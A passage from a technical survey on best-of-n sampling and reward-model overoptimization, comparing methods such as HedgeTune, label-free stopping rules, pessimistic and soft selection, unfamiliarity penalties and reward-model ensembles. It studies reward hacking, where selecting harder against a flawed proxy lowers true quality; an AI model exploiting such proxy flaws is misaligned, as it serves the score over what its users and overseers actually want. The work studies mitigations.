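One of the four possible shapes in Khalaf and colleagues' "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" result is a steady rise, so true quality need not fall as n grows. It keeps falling at large n only if the proxy's highest-scoring answers get worse as their scores rise, so any fall is temporary if the proxy ranks its top answers correctly.

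The theorem is also too broad as stated, because its conclusion doesn't follow from a bounded true reward alone. Take r(u) = 1 − u + u^20 − u^2000, which stays between 0 and 2. The expected true reward falls from 0.55 at n = 1 to 0.36 at n = 5, rises to 0.82 at n = 200, and falls to 0.09 at n = 20,000, so the curve turns twice. The published proof mistakenly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

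The conclusion holds for best-of-n if r(u) changes direction at most once. Such a function crosses any level at most twice, and averaging it over the best-of-n densities cannot add crossings, so R(n) also changes direction at most once. Many reward models plausibly meet this condition, but it needs to be checked.

### Solving for the peak

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in an algorithm called HedgeTune, which works as follows for best-of-n:

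1. Collect answers to a set of calibration prompts, with both the proxy reward and the true reward of each answer.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u.
3. Find the n at which the derivative of R(n) is zero, using a standard numerical method such as bisection.
4. Round to the nearest whole number.

The equation to solve is

∫ r(u) · u^(n−1) · (1 + n ln u) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10, that percentile is 0.905, so a slightly larger n shifts some of the selection probability from the lower 90.5% of the ranking to the top 9.5%. At the best n, this shift brings no net gain.

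For a worked example, let r(u) = u − u^99. True quality then rises with the proxy score until about the 95th percentile, where it reaches 0.94, and drops to zero at the very top. The average of u^k over the best-of-n density is n/(n + k), so

R(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99)

The derivative of expected quality is 1/(n + 1)² − 99/(n + 99)², which is zero when n + 99 = √99 × (n + 1). This gives n = √99, or about 9.95, so HedgeTune returns 10. Expected quality is 0.82 at n = 10, 0.49 at n = 100 (about the same as for a single answer), and 0.09 at n = 1,000.

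A zero derivative can also mark the lowest point of a curve that falls and then rises. The equation has no solution if the curve only rises or only falls. Calculating the whole curve is therefore safer, and it also reveals any second turn. The subset method from the 2022 experiments can do this with the same labelled answers.

HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs the true reward of every calibration answer, which meant about 10 million gold scores in the experiment with small proxies. Khalaf and colleagues suggest having a strong language-model judge or a compute-heavy reward model label the answers once. The chosen n then maximizes the scores from that judge or reward model, including their errors.

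HedgeTune found the exact peak in a constructed example, and it also found peaks in the runs with trained proxies where quality rose and then fell. These experiments used the same answers to plot each curve and find its peak, so they don't show how well a number of samples chosen on one set of prompts works on another.

### What the alternatives require

Other methods need fewer labels or provide a margin of error. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the curve from one label per prompt. Yano and colleagues use no labels, Sarkar and Baichoo put error bands around the whole curve, and Iyengar plans a budget from a small labelled pilot.

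| Method | Labels of true quality | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | Every calibration answer | An estimated peak, without a margin of error |
| Stopping rule (Yano and colleagues) | None | A separate stopping point for each question, without a guarantee |
| Policy evaluation (Schweisthal and colleagues) | One answer per prompt | A budget that, with enough prompts, is probably no worse than one sample |
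| Certified curve (Sarkar and Baichoo) | A small share of the answers | Error bands that hold for all budgets at once on a fixed benchmark |
| Planner (Iyengar) | Every answer in a pilot | A choice of models, samples and checks, with a formal guarantee too loose to be useful |

### Stopping without labels

The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues fits two bell curves to the proxy scores for the current question as answers arrive. It treats the group with the higher mean as right and the other as wrong. If the lower group has the larger spread, the rule estimates n*, the number of samples at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one. Sampling stops once that many answers have been drawn, and the rule selects the one with the highest score. It never stops before 32 samples, because the approximation behind n* is unreliable for small budgets.

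Yano and colleagues used the answer keys to check the assumption that right answers score higher on average. The assumption failed in 11% of cases. In most of those, wrong answers' scores also had the larger spread, so the rule would not stop and would do no better than ordinary best-of-n. In 1.4% of all cases, right answers' scores had the lower mean but the larger spread, so the rule could stop too soon and miss a later recovery.

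Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means would reduce the share of potentially harmful cases to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share in which stopping can help from 71% to 57%. The same threshold is stricter for some reward models than for others. On MATH, with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average gap was about 0.9 for the Allen Institute's model and 7 for Skywork's Llama model.

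These checks compare the true groups of right and wrong answers, but they don't show whether the two fitted curves match those groups. If wrong answers come in two kinds with different typical scores, the fit could separate those two kinds instead of separating right answers from wrong ones.

The next table compares ordinary best-of-n with the stopping rule at a maximum of 8,192 samples. As before, the affected questions are those on which accuracy fell.

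| Reward model | Affected, ordinary | Affected, with stopping | All questions, ordinary | All questions, with stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% |

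On the affected questions, the rule recovered only about 30% to 45% of the accuracy lost between 32 and 8,192 samples. Across all questions, it barely changed accuracy at 8,192 samples and lowered it by up to 0.4 percentage points at smaller budgets. Its clearest benefit was saving a fifth to a third of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy. Stopping every question at 32 samples would save far more computation but lose the 3 to 6 points of accuracy that larger budgets added overall.

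### One label per prompt

Companies often have a record of past answers, with a rating or outcome for each. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to use such a record to estimate how best-of-n would have performed, even if the company can sample from the model but cannot see the probabilities of the samples.

Best-of-n returns an answer whose score is at percentile u about n·u^(n−1) times as often as the model generates it. To find the percentile of each recorded answer, the method samples extra unlabelled answers to the same prompt and scores them. A simple estimate then multiplies each recorded reward by n·u^(n−1) and averages over prompts.

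The full method also uses a model that predicts true reward. For each prompt, the estimate is

predicted reward of the best-of-n answer + n·u^(n−1) × (recorded reward − predicted reward of the recorded answer)

The unlabelled answers supply the first term as well, and the same pool can be used for every budget up to about the size of the pool. The correction removes the bias on average even if the predictions are wrong, and if they are accurate, the correction is small and the estimate is precise. Statisticians call this kind of estimate *doubly robust*.

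Large budgets are hard to evaluate because most of the weight falls on a few top-ranked answers. At n = 8, a recorded answer at the middle of the ranking gets a weight of 0.06 and one at the top gets 8. At n = 256, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 20, while one at the 95th gets almost nothing. When only the weights are used, 1,000 recorded answers provide about as much information as 230 direct observations of best-of-8, but only about as much as eight direct observations of best-of-256.

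In a simulation with a deliberately poor predictor, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95% of the time at n = 8 and 94% at n = 256, but they were almost nine times as wide at n = 256. Intervals computed from the predictions without the correction never contained the true value.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two ways to choose the sampling budget n. Value Maximization picks the budget with the highest estimated value. Safe Improvement calculates a lower confidence bound on each budget's gain over a single answer, adjusted for the number of budgets compared. It picks the budget with the highest bound, or returns a single answer if no bound is above zero. As the number of prompts grows, the probability that this choice is worse than a single answer falls to the chosen error rate or below.

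The tests of the method used 1,319 GSM8K problems, 512 stored answers per problem from each of three models, and two reward models. When an older 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, OASST-RM-2.1, selected the answers, accuracy peaked and then fell for all three answering models as the number of samples grew. For Qwen3.5-4B with this reward model, always drawing 256 samples often did worse than drawing one. Both selection rules, Safe Improvement and Value Maximization, avoided most of this harm, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices.

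Safe Improvement protects against doing worse than a single answer, but it can still choose a budget past the peak. In the worked example with a peak at 10 samples, a budget of 50 would satisfy the guarantee, even though its expected quality is 0.64 rather than 0.82. With enough data, the method does find the best budget among those it compares, but comparing large budgets requires a large record.

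### Trusting the whole curve

The winner's curse also applies to choosing a budget, because the highest of many estimated points on a curve is likely to be an overestimate. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore construct bands that contain the true accuracy at every budget at once with 95% probability. This guarantee holds however the budget is chosen. When the bands do contain the true accuracies, the budget with the highest lower limit has an accuracy within one full band width of the best.

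Such bands require many samples. For 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and budgets up to 64, 6,400 answers are enough to estimate every point. Guaranteeing that each estimate is within 1/32 (3.1 percentage points) of the true value takes 192,000 answers with a simple fixed design.

Much of that data is needed because questions are picked at random, and some are much easier than others. At a budget of 64, differences between questions account for about three quarters of the variation in whether the selected answer is right. A benchmark is a fixed list, so a test that uses every question equally often doesn't need extra data to average out those differences.

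Their *paired audit* draws two separate series of answers to each question. If the two selected answers are usually both right or both wrong, little random variation remains and the band can narrow quickly. The audit stops extending each series once its estimates for the largest budgets are precise enough. An answer needs a correctness label only if it outscores every earlier one in its series, which happens fewer than five times on average in a series of 64.

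Sarkar and Baichoo tested this on new answers from the model gpt-6-luna, using the model's own average log-probability as the proxy score. The audit used an average of 79,133 answers and 6,160 labels. Best-of-n accuracy rose by only 3.1 points, from 73.6% to 76.7%, while the bands guaranteed only that the chosen budget would be within 6.3 points of the best. That guarantee was too loose to show which budget was best, or even that sampling helped. Narrower bands would need more data, and the part of that requirement due to random variation quadruples each time the width halves.

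On 185 stored collections of scored answers, the paired audit typically needed 26% fewer answers than the competing method that needed the fewest for budgets up to 64 samples, and 47% fewer for budgets up to 1,024. At 64 samples, it needed fewer answers on 175 of the collections. When Sarkar and Baichoo asked for bands only half as precise, the paired audit needed more answers on every collection, because its first two visits to each question already used more than a simple design needed.

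For moderate budgets, finding the exact best number of samples may matter less than it appears to. Across 217 collections, every benchmark's accuracy at 64 samples was within 3.1 points of its best value at any budget up to 64. On these benchmarks, choosing 64 samples instead of the best smaller number wastes computation but lowers average accuracy only a little.

### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses which models to use, how many answers to draw, and how much checking to do. It first uses a pilot, usually of 32 labelled answers per task, to estimate how task difficulty and verifier errors vary. It then applies the success formulas for accept-or-reject and top-score selection to every option within the budget and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

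Iyengar ran the pilot on half of the tasks in each benchmark and tested the plan on the other half. The planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. The table compares the planner's shortfall with a fixed rule's in each setting.

| Setting | Planner's shortfall | Fixed rule | Fixed rule's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
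| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model | 0.94 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | One judge call per answer | 0.10 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | One judge call per answer | 2.58 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, acceptance threshold | 0.33 | Threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |

The 12-point loss on MATH overstates how badly the rule would do in practice. Even one answer from the strongest model exceeded the small budgets, so the rule submitted nothing there. Anyone using it would switch to a model that fit the budget. The difference on CodeContests could be due to chance.

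The planner's results also depend on which version is used. On SWE-Bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task had a shortfall of 2.36 points, not much better than the fixed threshold's. A procedure that chose between the two versions automatically had a shortfall of 0.56 points.

Inaccurate forecasts can still lead to a good choice. For example, if every option's predicted success is ten points too high, the ranking of the options doesn't change. On MATH, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but the shortfall was only 0.54 points. Iyengar also proves a limit on the shortfall, but with 70 pilot tasks and 70 test tasks, it allows 60 points for chance differences between the two halves. That is too loose to support the planner, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

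Most of these tests used accept-or-reject selection, where extra samples never lower the success rate. They show that a pilot can help divide a budget, but they provide less evidence about where best-of-n performance peaks. For top-score selection on SWE-Bench Verified, SPLIT's forecasts beyond the pilot were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple power law fitted to the pilot results.

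### Does one budget suit every prompt?

HedgeTune, policy evaluation and certified curves all give one budget for a whole set of prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. In Sarkar and Baichoo's curves for 60 MATH questions with one reward model, accuracy on individual questions ranges from 0 to 1 while the benchmark average rises smoothly.

An invented example shows how much quality can be lost by using the same n for every prompt. On half the prompts, quality rises steadily with the proxy score, so r(u) = u and best-of-n achieves n/(n + 1). On the other half, quality falls steadily as the proxy score rises, so r(u) = 1 − u and best-of-n achieves 1/(n + 1). The average over all prompts is exactly 0.5 for every n, which hides the opposite effects of sampling on the two halves. Drawing 100 samples for each prompt in the first half and one for each prompt in the second would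 raise the average to 0.745.

Averaging over prompts can also add a turn to the curve. In the earlier example with two turns, r(u) was the sum of 1 − u and u^20 − u^2000, each of which changes direction at most once. If a dataset had equal numbers of prompts of these two types, its average curve would turn twice, even though the theorem holds for each prompt. Solving for a single peak on the average curve could then return a local minimum, which is the worst budget nearby.

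Yano and colleagues' rule adapts to each prompt, but it helps least on prompts where the proxy gives worse answers higher scores, because it relies on higher-scoring answers being better.

Accept-or-reject selection is a safer way to adapt, because it can stop at the first accepted answer and spend the remaining attempts on other tasks. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests using measured success rates. Reusing the saved attempts raised success by an average of 0.56 percentage points over the planner's fixed allocation, to about the level of the best fixed allocation in hindsight. At a budget of 16 per task, success rose from 7.1% to 7.8%. Most of the improvement came from stopping early, and choosing a different model for each task added little.

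With best-of-n, a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is good, so there is no equivalent signal to stop sampling. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest that future work could use their per-prompt estimates to learn a budget for each prompt. Each estimate is very noisy, since one label can count up to 256 times at n = 256, so the method would have to combine results from many similar prompts.

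## Can a different selection rule keep extra samples from doing harm?

Several selection rules stop true quality from collapsing as the number of samples grows. Some limit how strongly a high proxy score can favor an answer, and others lower the scores of unusual answers. Nearly all require tuning, and some do worse than best-of-n when the reward model is reliable.

### How much damage can a small average error do?

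Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a selection rule must lose when its reward model is imperfect. They make two assumptions about each prompt. The first is that the reward model is accurate on average over answers sampled from the base language model. Its mean squared error on these answers, the average of (proxy reward − true reward)², is ε².

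The second assumption is that the base model gives good answers a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues call this coverage, which here doesn't mean pass@n. They compare the base model, which generates answer y with probability p(y), with an ideal selector, which returns y with probability π(y). They measure coverage by C, the average of π(y)/p(y) over the ideal selector's answers, and a small C means good coverage. If 10% of the base model's answers are right and the ideal selector returns one of those at random, every ratio is 10, so C = 10.

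For any selection rule with an average ratio of C′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the reward model's average error on the returned answers to ε√C′. For best-of-n, the ratio at percentile u is about n·u^(n−1), so C′ is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The limit on the error therefore grows roughly in proportion to √n, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow this fast, apart from logarithmic factors. Their construction relies on answers that the base model rarely generates and the reward model overrates. In a simplified version, nearly every answer has a true reward and a proxy reward of δ, but one answer in n has a true reward of zero and a proxy reward very slightly above δ. The squared error is about δ² on these bad answers and zero on the rest, so ε² = δ²/n and δ = ε√n. Best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever it draws one, which happens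 about 63% of the time, so its average loss is about 0.63 × ε√n.

With ε = 0.05, that is 0.13 at n = 16, 0.32 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 400. Each figure is for a different reward model, because the example changes with n. The theorem guarantees that for each n some reward model causes this much loss, not that the loss from a single reward model grows forever. With the reward model built for n = 100, the loss levels off at 0.5.

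In the worst case, any selection rule loses at least ¼ε√C, whatever its budget. Best-of-n can't always get close to this minimum, because it has only n to adjust. It loses about C/n by missing good answers when n is small, and about ε√n when n is large. Balancing the two gives an n of about (C/ε)^(2/3) and a loss of about (Cε²)^(1/3). If C = 4, ε = 0.01 and the maximum reward is 1, then ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n would draw about 54 samples and lose 0.074, compared with a minimum of about 0.02.

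Best-of-n matches the minimum, up to a logarithmic factor, when the largest ratio π(y)/p(y) is as small as the average one. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and the ideal selector picks a random right one. The theory therefore predicts that, on questions with an answer key, a different selection rule will have little advantage over best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Capping each answer's advantage

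The rule that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the sampling budget from the strength of selection. A setting β controls the strength:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) is 1.
3. Use max(0, (score − λ)/β) as each answer's weight, so that answers scoring below λ have none.
4. Go through a second set of n answers, accepting each one with a probability equal to its weight divided by (maximum reward − λ)/β. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra unselected answer if the rule accepts none.

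For four answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the weights give these chances of selection:

| β | λ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 6% | 19% | 31% | 44% |

The rule approximates the distribution that maximizes average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. As explained in the discussion of KL penalties, shifting probability toward a few rare, extreme answers leads to a large chi-squared penalty. Each answer's weight stays below roughly the maximum reward divided by β, however large n becomes, whereas in best-of-n the top answer's advantage keeps growing with n.

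Once n exceeds about 1/β, apart from a logarithmic factor, the loss is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The best choice, β = ε/√C, reduces this to a multiple of ε√C, which matches the minimum for any rule. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, β is 0.005 and the rule needs about 200 samples. The guarantee sets a floor on true quality, but quality that starts above the floor can still decline towards it. Choosing the best β also requires knowing C and ε, which a team usually doesn't know.

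### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question in GSM8K, a sample of MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They compared best-of-8,192 with their rule, using the β that worked best for it. The table shows how much each method changed Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single answer.

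| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma, 2B | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama, 3B | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, the pessimistic rule turned a clear loss into a modest gain. With ArmoRM, its gain on GSM8K was about a sixth smaller than best-of-n's, a difference of about four standard errors. The difference on MATH could be due to chance. On one GSM8K question examined in the paper, ArmoRM scored a correct answer above every wrong one, so extra samples could only help best-of-n.

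The comparison also gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept n fixed. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong questions. Their only test on open-ended requests used 128 prompts, and the results were too noisy to show whether either method was better.

### Does best-of-n look better if only wins count?

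Sriraman and Block (2026) partly defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. They measure the reward model's error by ε_pw, the share of random pairs of answers it orders wrongly. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not ε_pw or the answer that best-of-n returns.

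By this measure, the loss from best-of-n is at most about n × ε_pw, plus a term for good answers that n samples are unlikely to include. The first term arises because best-of-n never returns an answer more than n times as often as the base model generates it, so it can't multiply the share of wrongly ordered pairs by more than n. Sriraman and Block prove that every other rule has a worst-case loss of the same form, so best-of-n with the best n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n can still overoptimize if n is too large, because the first term grows with n.

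Win rate and average reward can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose the base model's answers are all worth 50 points. One rule returns a 51-point answer 95% of the time and a 0-point answer otherwise, so its win rate is 95% but its average reward is only about 48.5. Another rule always returns a 50-point answer, so its win rate is 50%, counting ties as half, and its average reward is 50. Win rate is reasonable for a chatbot whose bad answers waste a few seconds. Average reward is better for an agent whose worst mistakes do serious harm, provided someone can quantify that harm.

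If answers are either right or wrong, the choice of measure doesn't matter. When the selected answer is right with probability a and the base model's answer is right with probability b, the win rate is (1 + a − b)/2, so both measures favor the more accurate rule. Experiments on mathematics benchmarks therefore can't show which theory is more useful for open-ended requests.

To stop the decline at large n, Sriraman and Block propose keeping the highest-scoring 1/M of the samples and returning one of them at random. With M = 10 and 1,000 samples, the rule picks from the top 100. Its loss is at most about M × ε_pw, plus a term for good answers that this selection still misses and a term that shrinks as 1/n, so increasing n doesn't raise the bound. They also prove that cases exist in which the pessimistic rule, even with the best β, loses many times more win rate than this one. They expect best-of-n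 to remain the usual choice when quality doesn't need to hold up at large n.

### Softening or randomizing the choice

Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues introduced in 2025, also draws n answers and scores them. It then returns answer i with probability

e^(θr_i) / Σ_j e^(θr_j)

where r_i is the answer's proxy reward and θ sets the strength of selection. At θ = 0 the choice is random, and as θ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and θ = 5, the probabilities are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%.

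As the number of samples n grows, this rule's output distribution approaches the one with the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That distribution is only as good as the proxy, and Huang and colleagues note that in some cases it can't achieve their guarantee at any θ.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method, described in the previous section, uses labelled answers to choose θ. At the best θ, true reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns, so selecting more strongly doesn't help further. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and made true reward fall as proxy reward rose among the top-scoring 5%. From about 50 samples onwards, soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at the same n. With small trained proxies, it reached the peak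 of the curve and stayed there. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best θ was zero.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the budget. It draws k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and then runs best-of-n with n = k + 1. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. Varying μ therefore covers nearly the whole range of policies that training with a KL penalty could produce.

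Best-of-Poisson is no better than best-of-n as a defence against overoptimization. It runs best-of-n with a randomly chosen n, so its average true reward is an average of points on the best-of-n curve and can't exceed the highest of them.

### The rules on one example

The table compares these rules on the first section's worked example, in which 99% of answers have a quality between 0 and 1 that equals their score, and 1% are worthless but score 2. It gives the calculated true quality at each rule's best setting. The last four rows assume an unlimited number of samples.

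| Rule | Best setting | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 9 or 10 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-Poisson | About 10 samples on average | 0.81 |
| Soft best-of-n on scores | θ ≈ 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Soft best-of-n on percentiles | θ ≈ 10.5 | 0.81 |
| Pessimistic rule | β ≈ 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 7 | 0.87 |

Choosing at random from the top seventh does best, because only 7% of those answers are worthless and the rest are very good. Two of the rules depend on the size of the scores, and the worthless answers' score of 2 is far above all the others. If those answers scored only just above 1, the pessimistic rule would reach 0.85, while the four rules that use only ranks or percentiles would perform the same as before. Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to percentiles before tuning soft best-of-n, and that conversion makes a large difference here.

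A poor setting is still harmful. With M = 100, the top 1% consists almost entirely of worthless answers, so quality falls towards zero as n grows, below even the 0.36 that best-of-100 reaches. These rules make extra samples safe only after someone has found a suitable selection strength, which requires some knowledge of true quality.

### Reading the strength from the scores

Hsu and colleagues' method, Best-of-Tails, tries to find a suitable strength for each prompt without labels. It scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and takes the top √n. For each score s in this group, it calculates log((1 − s₀)/(1 − s)), where s₀ is the next score below the group. The average estimates κ, the tail index described earlier, which is large when many answers score close to the maximum. If the top two scores are 0.95 and 0.90 and the next is 0.80, the estimate is (log 4 + log 2)/2, or about 1.04.

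The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, and gives an answer with score s the weight

[1 + (α − 1)s/τ]^(1/(α − 1))

where τ is a temperature. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight rises only linearly with the score. With τ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 beats one that scores 0.5 by 55 to 1 near α = 1, by 2.5 to 1 for a typical prompt with α = 1.5, and by 1.7 to 1 at α = 2.

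Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three answering models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the same four reward models as in the table above, and up to 1,024 samples. On GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, accuracy typically rose and then fell with best-of-n and soft best-of-n, while it levelled off early with the linear rule. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule, and its accuracy did not fall afterwards. A test on open-ended AlpacaFarm requests, with another reward model supplying the true reward, gave similar curves.

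The linear rule represents InferenceTimePessimism in this comparison, but its formula differs from the original. Huang and colleagues subtract a threshold, so low-scoring answers get no weight and a small β selects only the top answers. The formula in Best-of-Tails omits the subtraction, so an answer that scores 0.9 is at most 1.8 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5, however small τ becomes. If the experiments used this formula, it would explain at least part of the early levelling-off, and the results would be weak evidence against the original rule.

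Best-of-Tails also selects too weakly when κ is large because of correct answers, which is the harmless kind of heavy tail described earlier. Hsu and colleagues add that their estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and that κ₀ and the size of the top group need tuning.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat two answers with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unlike the model's usual ones. Their method, called caution, works as follows:

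1. Generate ordinary answers to a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label them.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those answers.
3. At test time, measure the predictor's squared error on each candidate. A large error suggests an unfamiliar answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

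The extra calculation takes about as much computation as running the reward model again. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K questions and tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reward model was OASST, the weakest in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n up to 512 and the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

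| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Unfamiliarity penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 points. The paper describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, but in its figures, accuracy falls 1.5 points from the peak. The paper's 15.5% gain is the relative increase from the reward model's accuracy at 512 samples to caution's peak.

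On the other two benchmarks, the penalty did better without the reward model. OASST's scores were so misleading there that using them at all lowered accuracy, so the results don't show what caution would add to a good reward model. The accuracies on MATH-500 are also very low for a model that answers about 80% of GSM8K correctly, and formatting may be part of the reason. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a long wrong answer without the required final line above a short correct answer that had it, and caution reversed that order. Caution may gain some of its accuracy by favoring answers in the expected format.

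The method does not need very precise tuning. When Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the combined score on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 80% to 81% for shares from 0.6 to 1, but only 76% at 0.4. The predictor had to be trained to reproduce the reward model's features, because accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 75% when the target was a randomly initialized network. A predictor that reproduced the features more accurately was slightly worse for selection, probably because it also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers well.

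If the reward model is reliable, caution could reject a correct answer merely because it is unusual. In the AIME problem where only one of 200 solutions was correct, rejecting that solution would leave no correct one to select. Yu and colleagues did not test caution on cases like this.

### Pooling several models

An older approach is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. Coste and colleagues proposed this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). If one model's error gives an answer too high a score, the other models may still score it lower. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Khalaf and colleagues later reused Coste and colleagues' data and setup.

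Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a simple model that explains why. Suppose m equally good models judge between a right and a wrong answer. Their judgements are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 in favor of the right answer, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of η. The pooled judgement is right with probability

Φ( √( m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

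where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, one model is right 84% of the time. Four independent models are right 98% of the time, but four with a correlation of 0.5 manage only 90%, and no number of them can exceed 92%. Reward models with similar training probably share many errors, which limits what an ensemble can gain.

SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, gives each model in the pool its own weight. The models can be reward models or ordinary language models, which score an answer by its log-probability. Wang and colleagues sample answers to about 200 labelled questions and adjust the weights to maximize the average true reward of the selected answers. A model that tends to score wrong answers above right ones can get a negative weight. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, a negative weight made an artificial proxy useful even when it was worse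 than guessing.

The main test pooled four small language models on GSM8K, with one of them generating the answers. The table gives average accuracy for 20 to 200 samples.

| Model that generates the answers | Single answer | Best-of-n with the best unweighted score | SLOP, highest pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
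| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The weighted pool gained 1.4 to 3.4 points when a weaker model generated the answers and nothing when the strongest did. For Gemma and Qwen2, Phi-3.5-mini had by far the largest weight. A single answer from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than any selection from the other three models' answers, so someone who can run all four models would do better to use Phi-3.5-mini to generate the answer. The best unweighted score is also a generous baseline, because the researchers chose it using the test results.

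### What each rule needs and gives up

Most of these methods add little computation to best-of-n, but they differ in the labels and extra models they require.

| Rule | What it needs besides the proxy score | What it gives up with a reliable reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic rule | A well-chosen β | About a sixth of the gain in one GSM8K test |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | A well-chosen M | The difference between the best answer and a typical one in the top group |
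| Soft best-of-n | Labelled answers to set θ | Little if θ is large |
| Best-of-Poisson | Labelled answers to set μ | A little, compared with best-of-n at its best n |
| Best-of-Tails | κ₀, τ and the size of the top group | Accuracy on prompts where many right answers score near the maximum |
| Caution | A trained predictor and a penalty strength | Possibly some unusual right answers |
| SLOP | Several models and about 200 labelled questions | Little accuracy, but extra computation for every model |

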